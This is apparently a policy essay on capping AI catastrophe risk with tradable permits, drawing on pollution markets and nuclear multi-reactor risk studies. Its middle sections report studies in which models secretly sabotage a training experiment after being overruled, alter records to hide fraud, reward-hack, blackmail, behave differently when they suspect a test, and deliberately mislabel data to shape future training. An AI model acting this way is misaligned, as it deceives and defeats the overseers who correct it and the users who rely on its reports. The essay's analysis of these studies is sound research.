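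California's carbon market, which opened in 2013, carries a different danger. Trading carbon permits could shift local pollution from one area to another, because factories that emit carbon dioxide also emit local pollutants that the market does not cap. In *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?*, Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2020) compared 106 regulated industrial facilities with 226 unregulated ones and modelled where the wind carried their emissions. Between 2012 and 2017, the market narrowed the pollution gap between disadvantaged areas and others by 6 to 10 percent a year, depending on the pollutant, though the gap widened in a few disadvantaged parts of Los Angeles County. They excluded power plants and refineries to separate the market's effect from that of other climate policies, so their main sample covers only 5 percent of the state's reported greenhouse gas emissions.

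Deschenes and Weber provide the closest comparison between trading and equal treatment. They studied a summer market in nitrogen oxides that covered power plants in the eastern United States from 2003 to 2008. They estimated what each generating unit would have emitted without the market, then estimated costs from the difference between that figure and its actual emissions. They also calculated the cost of achieving the same overall reduction by requiring every coal unit to cut its emissions by the same percentage.

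| | Cost per summer | Deaths avoided per summer |
|---|---|---|
| Market | $413 million | 303 |
| Equal percentage cuts | $2.5 billion | 305 |

The market achieved almost the same health benefit for a sixth of the cost, although about a third of the coal units made no cut or increased their emissions. Only deaths from fine particles were counted, because ozone was too complex to model in the same way. Trading did little harm because the units that could cut cheaply were not systematically in places where emissions did more or less damage. Deschenes and Weber warn that another market could turn out differently, although a regulator that knew each source's costs and damages could predict the result.

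These studies weaken the argument that trading usually creates hot spots, but most of these markets had some source-by-source limits, so the studies do not show that such limits are unnecessary. Under RECLAIM, facilities near the coast, where pollution was worse, could buy permits only from other coastal facilities. Factories in California's carbon market also had to obey local, state and federal air quality rules, many of which apply to individual sources.

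RECLAIM failed most seriously during California's electricity crisis, when power plants ran much harder than usual and needed more permits than they held. The price of a permit rose from about $2,000 a ton in January 2000 to more than $120,000 in March 2001. The regulator then removed fourteen power producers from the market, charged them $15,000 for each ton above their allocation, and required them to install the best available pollution controls. They returned in 2007. A permit market for AI could face the same pressure if a technical breakthrough made several developers want more permits at once.

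### What a hot spot would be for AI

Geography matters little for a catastrophe that would kill everyone, but risk could still concentrate in one developer, one kind of hazard or one short period.

Suppose one developer buys all 100 permits and releases a system certified at 1 percent. If the estimates are accurate, the total risk is almost the same as for ten independent systems at 0.1 percent each. But suppose each estimate has a 10 percent chance of being ten times too low. The true probabilities then sum to 1.9 percent on average in both cases. With one system, there is a 10 percent chance that the true figure is 10 percent, whereas the sum for ten systems with independent errors reaches 10 percent only if all ten estimates are wrong.

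Concentrating risk in one system therefore makes a very bad error more likely without changing the average true risk, as long as dangerous systems are as easy to assess as safer ones. But they may well be harder to assess. If a system certified at 1 percent had a 30 percent chance of being underestimated tenfold, while the chance for systems certified at lower risks was still 10 percent, the average true risk from the single system would be 3.7 percent. A limit on each system would keep developers in the range where assessors can estimate risk reliably.

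Trading could also concentrate risk in one hazard. Most of the permits might cover systems that could help someone make a biological weapon, because those safeguards are the most expensive to improve. This concentration would not by itself raise the total risk, and might lower it if the same attackers would succeed with any one of the systems. It would still matter for survivable disasters, because vaccine makers and hospitals would face more danger than they had prepared for. The regulator could cap each hazard separately, as US regulators once did for rocket launches.

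If developers could save permits, they might use a year's supply in one month. This would barely change the chance of catastrophe over the year, but spreading the risk over twelve months gives a regulator time to stop the risky activity after a warning sign. RECLAIM's permits expired after a year, which confined the effect of its generous early allocations to the programme's first years.

### What developers' own frameworks allow

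Most frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which state when they will add safeguards or hold back a model. The usual trigger is a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon. These thresholds apply to each model, so they resemble a limit on every system. But as of October 2025, GovAI found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly.

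| Developer and version | How the framework treats other developers' models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | May lower its safeguards if another developer reaches, or is about to reach, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May lower its safeguards in a similar case if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, but will stay more protective than the other developer |
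| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | May adjust its security if public models with weaker security have similar capabilities |
| Meta, February 2025 | Treats a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Considers how much a model adds to public research and existing tools |

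Anthropic's reason is that the added risk would be small in such a case. It also says it would push for US regulation to reduce the overall risk. OpenAI's reason is that its own safeguards can achieve only so much when a rival is less careful.

Whether this reasoning is sound depends on the hazard. Suppose nine developers each have a system with a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a tenth releases one at 1 percent. The nine then relax their safeguards until each of their systems reaches 0.9 percent, which is still safer than the tenth. If the danger comes from attackers who would use the weakest system anyway, the total risk can stay at 1 percent. If each system can fail by itself, the sum of the probabilities rises from 1.9 to 9.1 percent. GovAI adds that accidents are likely to increase with the number of people who use poorly protected models.

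A company also has to know that its rival is less careful. GovAI notes that when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model had passed the company's own threshold. Judging a competitor's model is harder, because a company has less access to it.

According to GovAI, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies assess their risk relative to openly available models for security measures (Commitment 6). It is less clear whether they may do so for safety measures (Commitment 5).

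Marginal risk has a sound use in assessing open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that such a model adds minimal risk if it only offers what people can already get cheaply and easily. It also cautions that a comparison at release is not enough, since users can remove safety protections afterwards.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose attackers have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without AI, 0.45 percent with existing models and 0.5 percent with a new one. The new model's marginal risk is 0.4 percentage points against a world without AI but only 0.05 against existing models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and recommends that they state it. *A Methodology for Quantitative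 AI Risk Modeling* (2025) observes that loss of human control over AI has no earlier level of risk to subtract, so a system's marginal risk of causing it, measured against a world without AI, is its standalone probability.

The thresholds also lack the numbers needed to limit each system's probability of catastrophe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every provider below 25 percent on whether outsiders could verify its stated risk tolerance, and marked Google DeepMind down for letting marginal risk relative to competitors justify releasing a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) identifies unresolved problems at every stage of risk management, including how to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

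### A ceiling inside a cap

The main objection to per-system limits is that the total risk can grow with the number of systems. If each system may carry a 0.1 percent risk, ten independent systems can bring the total to 1.0 percent and thirty can bring it to 3.0 percent, even if every developer complies. In aviation, a limit per flight-hour likewise allows twice as many accidents when people fly twice as much.

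Developers could also exploit the definition of a system. A developer that could not release a model with a 0.3 percent probability of catastrophe might split it into three specialised models at 0.1 percent each. A limit for each developer would prevent this, but the total could still rise as new developers entered. The regulator could instead divide a fixed total of 1 percent equally, giving three developers about 0.33 percent each and cutting this to 0.25 percent when a fourth arrived. The first three would then have to make their systems safer or withdraw them, whatever the cost.

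Adding a ceiling on each system to a capped market deals with both problems. Suppose the regulator issues 100 permits and also forbids any system with a risk above 0.4 percent. In the first trade between A and B, A would have to cut its risk from 0.5 to 0.4 percent, but it could still sell the ten freed permits to B. B could not raise its system's risk to 0.7 percent by buying more permits, and a fourth developer could not enter without permits from the other three.

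The ceiling has to be high enough for permits to be worth trading. With three systems and a ceiling of 0.33 percent, the overall cap would have no effect, because the developers could not use more than 100 permits between them. At 0.4 percent they could use 120, so permits would be scarce and worth trading. A lower ceiling gives more protection against errors in assessing one very dangerous system but removes more of the savings from trade. The power-plant study suggests those savings can be large, although equal percentage cuts are a stricter rule than a ceiling, which affects only the most dangerous systems.

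If the market uses exchange rates, the ceiling should still apply to each system's standalone probability, because a 3-point ceiling on contributions to the total would have allowed all three developers in the 89.28 percent example. Permits could then reflect how much a system adds to the total, while the ceiling would prevent any developer from using its rivals' recklessness as an excuse. A developer that tested less because a competitor had entered would still have to stay below the ceiling, however many permits it held.

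## How far the failures of different AI systems share causes

For permits to reflect how much a system adds to the total probability of catastrophe, the regulator must know how much that system's failures overlap with those of other systems. Nobody can measure this overlap directly, because no AI catastrophe has happened. Researchers have instead measured how often models from different developers make the same mistakes and how often they misbehave in the same simulated situations.

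Exchange rates are needed only if some systems share more causes of failure than others. In the ten-system example, one-for-one trading raised the total only because the new system lacked the fault that the others shared. A regulator therefore needs to know which systems overlap most, as well as the average overlap.

### Models that give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions on two public leaderboards. Two good models agree whenever both are right, so their overall agreement is weak evidence that they share failures. Kim and colleagues therefore counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

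| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than random choice would predict, and so did 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm.

Models from the same developer overlapped more, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy made a bigger difference. In the Helm regression, two models of average accuracy from different developers agree on 60 percent of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agree on about 74 percent. Frontier developers build the most accurate models, so their systems may overlap more than average.

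Public information doesn't always explain why different models give the same wrong answers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

A regulator might be able to detect some of this overlap from outside. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models from 20 providers. They compared the answers using file compression, because two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. They then gave the same models ten standard tests. Pairs of models whose open-ended answers had less similar patterns shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests.

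The relationship was weak, with an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and for similarity of meaning. When groups of five models voted on each answer, the groups chosen for diversity were wrong on 11.4 questions in 100, compared with 12.7 for other groups whose models were just as accurate individually. Tieman and Markou think the gain is small partly because current models differ little from one another. A comparison like this could help a regulator decide which systems to examine together, but it is far too imprecise to set an exchange rate.

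### Easy and hard questions

Models with nothing in common still fail on the same questions if some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models independently answer a test with 50 easy questions, which each model gets wrong 10 percent of the time, and 50 hard ones, which each gets wrong half the time. Both are wrong on 1 percent of the easy questions and 25 percent of the hard ones, which is 13 percent of the test. Multiplying their overall error rates, which are 30 percent each, would give only 9 percent.

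The models show no excess of shared failures once an analyst accounts for the difficulty of each question, although comparing 13 percent with 9 percent alone suggests that they fail together suspiciously often.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this correction to data from the same two leaderboards. They used all the models' answers to estimate how difficult each question was and how tempting each wrong answer was. The excess correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

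But the correction can also hide real overlap. If every model has the same weakness, they all fail on the same questions, and the calculation treats those questions as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated, although they probably share designs and training data. The correlation appeared when the researchers added other companies' models, which did well on some of the questions OpenAI's models got wrong. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement without a direct link between the models.

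The HELM results did not show whether the models really overlap. The Hugging Face results were clearer. Even after the correction, the models fell into two clusters, which seemed to reflect who had built them and how. Differences between subjects, such as mathematics and reading, did not explain the clusters.

The right baseline for a permit market depends on what the regulator wants to calculate. To estimate the total probability, the regulator should count overlap from both difficult questions and shared training, because the same overlap lowers the total by the same amount whichever one causes it. In the example, at least one of the two models is wrong on 47 percent of the questions, compared with 51 percent if all the questions were equally hard.

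Exchange rates depend on why the systems' failures overlap. A situation that is hard for every existing system is probably hard for a new one too, so replacing one system with another leaves the total about the same. Overlap that comes from a particular training method does not extend to a new system trained differently. The two clusters on Hugging Face are therefore better evidence about exchange rates than the 60 percent average on Helm.

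The choice of baseline also affects a result about forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Some of the answers were probably in the models' training data, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the 27 percent of questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation was then 0.78.

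These correlations are weaker evidence of shared causes than they look, because the outcome is part of every forecaster's error. When an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction. Even if two people each picked a number between 0 and 100 percent at random, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75 if half the events happened. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but these are comparable only if those studies measured errors in the same way.

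A more informative result from Spiro is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This shared bias matters for a regulator that relies on AI models to estimate risk.

### From wrong answers to catastrophes

No one can convert these measurements into a correlation between catastrophes. The total probability of catastrophe depends on how often systems fail together, and the 60 percent figure on Helm covers only how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two models that are each wrong on 30 percent of a test could both be wrong on 5 percent of the questions or on 30 percent, and in either case choose the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those questions.

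Wrong exam answers are common and usually mean that a model lacks some knowledge or skill. A catastrophe would be rare, and a system would probably need considerable skill to cause one. A model that gains skill could therefore give fewer wrong answers but become more likely to cause a catastrophe.

In addition, every model in these studies answered the same questions, whereas systems in use face different situations, so two systems with the same weakness might never both meet the conditions that trigger it in the same year. The exam results make it plausible that separately developed systems share dangerous weaknesses, but a regulator can't use the results to calculate how far the total probability of catastrophe falls below the sum of the systems' individual probabilities.

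### How developers come to share a weakness

Developers train their models on much of the same public internet. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani 2022) tested whether decision-makers who share components produce more similar outcomes. Sharing training data reliably made the same people more likely to receive bad decisions from every decision-maker. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, depending on how each decision-maker adapted it.

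Models trained on the same data can share a weakness when the data leave something out. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) considers a rare group that happens to be missing from a dataset. Every model trained on that dataset may fail on the group, and retraining with different random settings doesn't help, because the data contain no examples of the group to learn from.

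Suppose one case in 1,000 is of a dangerous kind, and a dataset contains 1,000 randomly chosen cases. The chance that it includes none of the dangerous kind is about 37 percent. If ten developers share the dataset, the chance that all ten have this gap is also about 37 percent. If each collects its own, the chance that all ten have it falls to about 1 in 22,000, but the chance that at least one does rises to 99 percent. Separate datasets therefore protect against all the developers failing at once, but they don't make it less likely that at least one fails unless developers use the extra data to fill each other's gaps.

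Similar training methods can also cause different systems to fail in the same way. Most developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for scoring well on a task. A model can learn to raise its score without doing what the developer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Two developers who never exchange data or code could still produce models with this fault.

A weakness can also spread when developers train one model on another's outputs. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a harmless case at OpenAI, where an automated scoring system gave higher marks to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, OpenAI trained new models on those answers, and several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively. Models trained on a rival company's outputs could pick up more dangerous habits in the same way. *What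 Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which tested 32 openly available models from 13 families, concludes that training on another model's outputs may systematically weaken a model's safeguards.

Finally, developers and their customers can depend on the same suppliers. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes harm that spreads because many services use one model from harm that occurs when several similar models fail together. The faulty update that Nagaraj and Lee analysed is an example of the first kind. If all the affected copies come from one developer, its certified estimate should already cover them. But a supplier that serves several developers, such as a cloud company that runs their monitoring software, makes their certified estimates overlap.

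Tieman and Markou mention the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of near-identical agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. This is evidence that copies of similar models can fail together, but much weaker evidence that models from rival developers can.

### Alignment techniques that can fail together

Alignment techniques are methods for making AI systems act as their developers intend. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined seven of them against seven conditions under which such techniques might fail.

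| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People compare a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI judges the answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
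| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, and training combines what they learn | 2 or 4 |

The count for iterated amplification is uncertain because the paper's summary table lists it as not prone to deception or collusion between AIs, while the text says it may be prone to both.

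Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the cheapest techniques to add to current systems, and they have five weaknesses in common. Each might fail if:

- AI abilities become very advanced or improve in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
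- Judging an answer is no easier than producing it.
- Models behave well in training but carry the wrong lesson into new situations.

Dung and Mai show why it matters whether failures are correlated, using an example in which a catastrophe happens only if ten safeguards all fail, and each fails 10 percent of the time. If the safeguards fail independently, the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, it is 10 percent.

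That calculation applies to several safeguards on one system, where overlap raises the system's standalone probability. If all developers rely on the same weak combination of safeguards, the assessor should raise every certified estimate, but the total will also fall further below the sum of the estimates.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on reasoning rather than experiments. They identify conditions under which a technique might fail but don't estimate how likely those conditions are. If established developers all rely on similar techniques, trading between them may be close to neutral. The case for an exchange rate would be stronger for a newcomer that used a very different approach, such as Scientist AI.

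### The same scenarios for different developers' models

Some recent studies put several companies' models through the same simulated situations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave models control of simulated computers. In one scenario, a model working at an AI company had objected to a training experiment, but its managers had decided to go ahead. The researchers counted how often the model secretly changed the experiment. In another, the founder of a failing company asked for help with paperwork that hid a payment to himself, and the researchers counted how often the model altered the records. They ran each scenario 20 times per model.

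| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Altered the company's records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Ten models, five of them in the table, never secretly sabotaged the experiment in a total of 200 runs. The model with the most secret sabotage altered records less often than most of the other models. This counts against a single fault explaining both kinds of misbehaviour, because the same models should then have done badly in both scenarios.

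Some behaviour was more widely shared. All twelve models in the sabotage test sometimes interfered with the experiment without permission, although most told the team what they had done.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results. They searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour and adjusted them while testing particular models, so another version of a scenario might have produced bad behaviour in a model that did well here. A model may also behave differently if a scenario looks like a test.

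*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from five developers on a broader set of 35 workplace scenarios, running each scenario 25 times per model. Their misbehaviour rates differed by up to 62 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never misbehaved, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the safety company Gray Swan found a similar range for reward hacking. In tests based on 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent.

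Developers can apparently remove a weakness that their rivals still have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which models from every developer tested sometimes used blackmail or leaked secrets. In *From 8B to Frontier*, a test of 22 models in similar scenarios, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models misbehaved in at most 1 percent of runs, while DeepSeek V3.2 misbehaved in 100 percent of runs in one scenario. Anyone who had based an exchange rate on the 2025 results would have assumed that the whole industry shared this weakness.

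A good result on one test doesn't rule out a shared weakness elsewhere. Constantin (July 2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all of them cheating.

These studies measure how often each model misbehaves, which is relevant to its certified estimate. That rate doesn't show how much two models' failures overlap. Suppose two models each misbehave in 7 of 35 scenarios. If they fail in the same scenarios, at least one of them misbehaves in 7, but if they have no failures in common, the total is 14. Zhang and colleagues publish results for each scenario, so researchers could measure this overlap. They would then face the same baseline problem as with exam questions, because some scenarios are more likely than others to make any model misbehave.

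### When every estimate is wrong in the same direction

Even if AI systems fail for unrelated reasons, their estimated probabilities of catastrophe can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an assessor certifies ten systems at 0.1 percent each, under a total cap of 1 percent, but the evaluation method misses two thirds of the risk in every system. The true probabilities then sum to 3 percent, three times the cap. Spreading the permits over more systems doesn't help, because the method underestimates the risk of each one.

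Even a method that is right on average can be dangerous if all the estimates depend on it. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the true risk is three times the estimate and a 75 percent chance that it is one third of the estimate. The average true risk then equals the estimate, because 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × ⅓ = 1.

| Errors in the ten estimates | Average true sum | Chance that the true sum is more than twice the cap |
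|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 0.35% |
| The same for every system | 1% | 25% |

If every estimate is wrong by the same factor, the cap no longer limits real risk to the intended level, but trading is not distorted. For example, if every estimate is three times too low, a trade of ten permits removes 0.3 percentage points of real risk from the seller's system and adds 0.3 points to the buyer's. The error also barely changes exchange rates when the risks are small, because it cancels when the regulator divides one system's effect by another's.

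An uneven error distorts both. If the estimate is accurate for the seller but three times too low for the buyer, the same trade removes 0.1 points of risk and adds 0.3. The market would encourage such trades, because systems whose danger the method underestimates need fewer permits than they should. Developers would have a reason to build more of these systems, even if nobody meant to deceive the assessor.

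Many models can recognise a test. If they behave better when they suspect one, tests will understate the risk from all of them. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) studied 13 frontier models and found that they generally scored highly on awareness of their situation, including whether someone was monitoring them. OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness limits what its alignment tests can establish about GPT-6 Astra.

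The size of this error could vary between models. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test, while models from other developers did so in at most 2. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also sabotaged the experiment most often, so suspecting a test does not always make a model behave better.

A method can also miss a problem because it tests the wrong thing. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the models that resorted to blackmail in 2025 had scored well on ordinary safety evaluations. They misbehaved only when researchers gave them conflicting goals and let them act on their own. An assessor who had used only the ordinary evaluations would have underestimated the risk from every developer's system.

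Using AI models as judges adds another shared source of error. Kim and colleagues found that a model marking another's exam answers accepts mistakes that it would have made itself. It therefore overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer.

Judges can also give wrong labels on purpose. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86 percent of the time when the prompt said that the correct label would be used to train future models not to refuse in such cases, and 17 percent of the time when it said that the wrong label would be used that way. Judges from other developers mislabelled far less often, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

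Adding more judges helps only if they make different errors. Spiro's three forecasting models all overestimated the chance of "yes", so an average of their forecasts would still have been about 11 percentage points too high. A regulator would learn more by testing some systems with an entirely different method. If those tests showed that the true probabilities were three times the usual estimates, the regulator could keep the true sum within the cap by issuing 33 permits instead of 100.

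### Uncertainty about a method that every developer uses

The failures of different AI systems are correlated in an assessor's calculations if the systems actually share a cause of failure, such as a faulty update, or if the assessor is uncertain about something they have in common, such as whether their training method is safe. These two sources of correlation affect the total differently.

Suppose ten developers use the same training method, and the assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the method is unsafe. If it is safe, none of the systems can cause a catastrophe. If it is unsafe, each system has a 10 percent chance of causing one, independently of the others. The assessor therefore certifies each system at a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, which is 10 percent of 10 percent.

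| Source of each system's 1% risk | Total probability |
|---|---|
| Separate faults in each system | 9.6% |
| A method that may be unsafe, after which systems fail separately | 6.5% |
| One event that makes all ten fail | 1% |

In the middle case, the method is either safe or unsafe, and the assessor doesn't know which. A single failure would prove the method unsafe and raise the estimate for each remaining system from 1 to 10 percent. If the assessor already knew whether the method was safe, one system's failure would not change the estimates for the others, because no event makes the systems fail together.

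*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that misbehaviour by OpenAI's earlier model Sol is evidence against Astra, because the company released them less than two months apart and probably trained them in similar ways. The argument is speculative, since OpenAI may have fixed the problem in between, but it is reasonable to treat one model's misbehaviour as evidence about another model trained in a similar way.

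This kind of uncertainty also affects exchange rates. Suppose one of the ten developers retires its system and a newcomer wants to enter with an unrelated method. On the assessor's current figures, the newcomer's system could have a risk of about 0.41 percent without raising the total. If the retired system's method is unsafe, that system had a risk of 10 percent, and the newcomer's could be just as high. If the method is safe, the retired system had no risk, so any risk from the newcomer raises the total. The rate of 0.41 is the best the assessor can do for now, but it will be wrong once the assessor learns whether the method is safe.

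New research could change all the estimates at once, even if the systems stayed the same. The ten developers need 1,000 permits between them while it is unknown whether the method is safe. If researchers prove it safe, the developers need none, and the permits lose most of their value. If researchers prove it unsafe, the developers need 10,000, and nobody has any to sell. Trading could not then bring the developers back within the cap, so the regulator would have to decide in advance whether they must withdraw their systems in that case.

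## Whether exchange rates can be estimated, and whether they beat one-for-one trading

Nobody has calculated an exchange rate between AI systems. But nuclear engineers have estimated how much the accident risks of neighbouring reactors overlap, and economists have compared exchange rates with one-for-one trading in pollution markets.

### Two reactors on one site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied the combined risk from a site with two almost identical reactors. Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, report that each reactor would suffer core damage, an accident that overheats and damages the fuel, about 125 times in a million years of operation. Both would suffer it together about 13 times in the same period.

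Adding the figures for the two reactors gives 250 per million years, but this counts every double accident twice. The rate of accidents that damage at least one core is 125 + 125 − 13, or 237, so the sum is about 5.5 percent too high. If the reactors always failed together, the sum would be twice the true rate.

Although 13 is small compared with 125, it is far more than chance would produce. Two independent reactors with this accident rate would both suffer core damage in the same year about once in 64 million years. The NRC's estimate is once in 77,000 years, more than 800 times as often. Adding the two reactors' probabilities gives a good estimate of the chance of at least one accident, but assuming independence would badly understate the chance of two.

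These figures also imply an exchange rate. Retiring one reactor would lower the site's accident rate by 112 per million years, which is 90 percent of that reactor's own rate. If its owner could sell the freed risk to an unrelated reactor, each unit of the retired reactor's risk should trade for about 0.9 units of the other reactor's risk.

### The search for shared causes

The NRC team began with initiating events, the events that start an accident. It kept events that would shut down both reactors at once, shut down one and weaken the other until it also had to stop, or weaken both until they had to stop. Five kinds remained: loss of power from the grid, certain fires, loss of service water (which cools essential equipment), earthquakes and high winds.

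For these events, the team then looked for anything else that could link the reactors and found little. The reactors share switchyards, an alternative power source and some emergency water supplies. They have identical components, some connected buildings, and staff who follow the same training and procedures. Common training could spread a mistake, but engineers generally believe it helps.

A link between reactors can also protect them. In *Multi-Unit Risk Assessment*, Wishart (2025) of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) notes that one reactor may be able to supply its neighbour with power or cooling. This lowers the neighbour's own risk, but the support may not be available when both reactors are in trouble.

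### Coupling factors

A coupling factor is the assumed probability that a failure in one reactor is accompanied by the same failure in the other. Cooper and Kuritzky used two values:

| Kind of failure | Coupling factor |
|---|---|
| Most failures in which several identical parts of one reactor fail together | 0.2 |
| Failures of very large groups of identical parts, such as some in the service water system | 1.0 |
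| Certain recovery actions, such as restoring grid power | 1.0 |
| Earthquake damage in the main cases the team considered | 1.0 |

A factor of 0.2 means that when a group of identical valves fails in one reactor, the matching valves in the other reactor also fail one time in five.

The team chose these general values because there is little data on such failures. According to NEI Magazine, speakers at an NRC conference session said the industry's database covers only about 100 events. They warned that assessments involving five, six or seven failed components might extrapolate beyond the data.

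For each combination of failures that could damage a core, the NRC team calculated how often it would damage both:

both = one × f × (c + p − cp)

Here "one" represents how often the combination damages the first reactor, and f is the frequency of initiating events that affect both reactors divided by the frequency of those that affect the first. c is the coupling factor, and p is the probability that the second reactor independently suffers core damage after the initiating event. The term cp avoids double-counting cases where both routes lead to core damage.

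Suppose a combination damages the first reactor 10 times in a million years, half of its initiating events affect both reactors, c is 0.2 and p is 0.001. Both cores are then damaged about once in a million years (10 × 0.5 × 0.2008). Without the coupling factor, the figure would be 0.005. Nearly all of the result therefore comes from the coupling factor, which the team chose by judgement.

The chance of at least one accident is much less sensitive to that judgement. If the true rate of double accidents were half or twice the NRC's estimate, the rate of accidents damaging at least one core would be 243.5 or 224 per million years instead of 237. A rough coupling factor is good enough for estimating this rate because the overlap is small.

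Cooper and Kuritzky call their coupling factors conservative because high values make double accidents look more likely. But high values also increase the estimated overlap between accidents, which lowers the estimated chance of at least one. A cautious regulator capping that chance would choose low factors, and a factor of zero would bring the estimate close to the simple sum. An AI regulator would therefore have to know which probability its cap limits before deciding whether to err high or low.

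### Double accidents by hazard

The NRC's results differ greatly between hazards. These are the rates per million years of operation:

| Hazard | Events that could affect both reactors | Events that damage both cores | Share of double accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 1,927 | 6.9 | 53% |
| Loss of service water | 35 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Loss of grid power | 11,497 | 1.8 | 14% |
| High winds | 8,890 | 0.8 | 6% |
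| Selected fires | 52,360 | 0.3 | 2% |

Loss of service water is the rarest event in the table, but it damages both cores about one time in eleven. Fires that could affect both reactors are about 1,500 times as common, yet they cause far fewer accidents that damage both cores.

The strength of an earthquake matters even more. About one in 20,000 of the weakest earthquakes in the study, with shaking of 0.1 to 0.3 times the acceleration of gravity, would damage both cores. The share rises to 14 percent at 0.7 to 0.9 times gravity and 90 percent at 1.1 to 1.5 times.

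The team assumed that an earthquake usually has the same effect on matching parts of both reactors. Rocky Summit of the engineering company Enercon told the NRC conference that ground conditions can vary within a few hundred metres, so an earthquake might affect neighbouring reactors differently. After preliminary calculations, the NRC team concluded that its assumption did not inflate the results enough to justify a more elaborate analysis.

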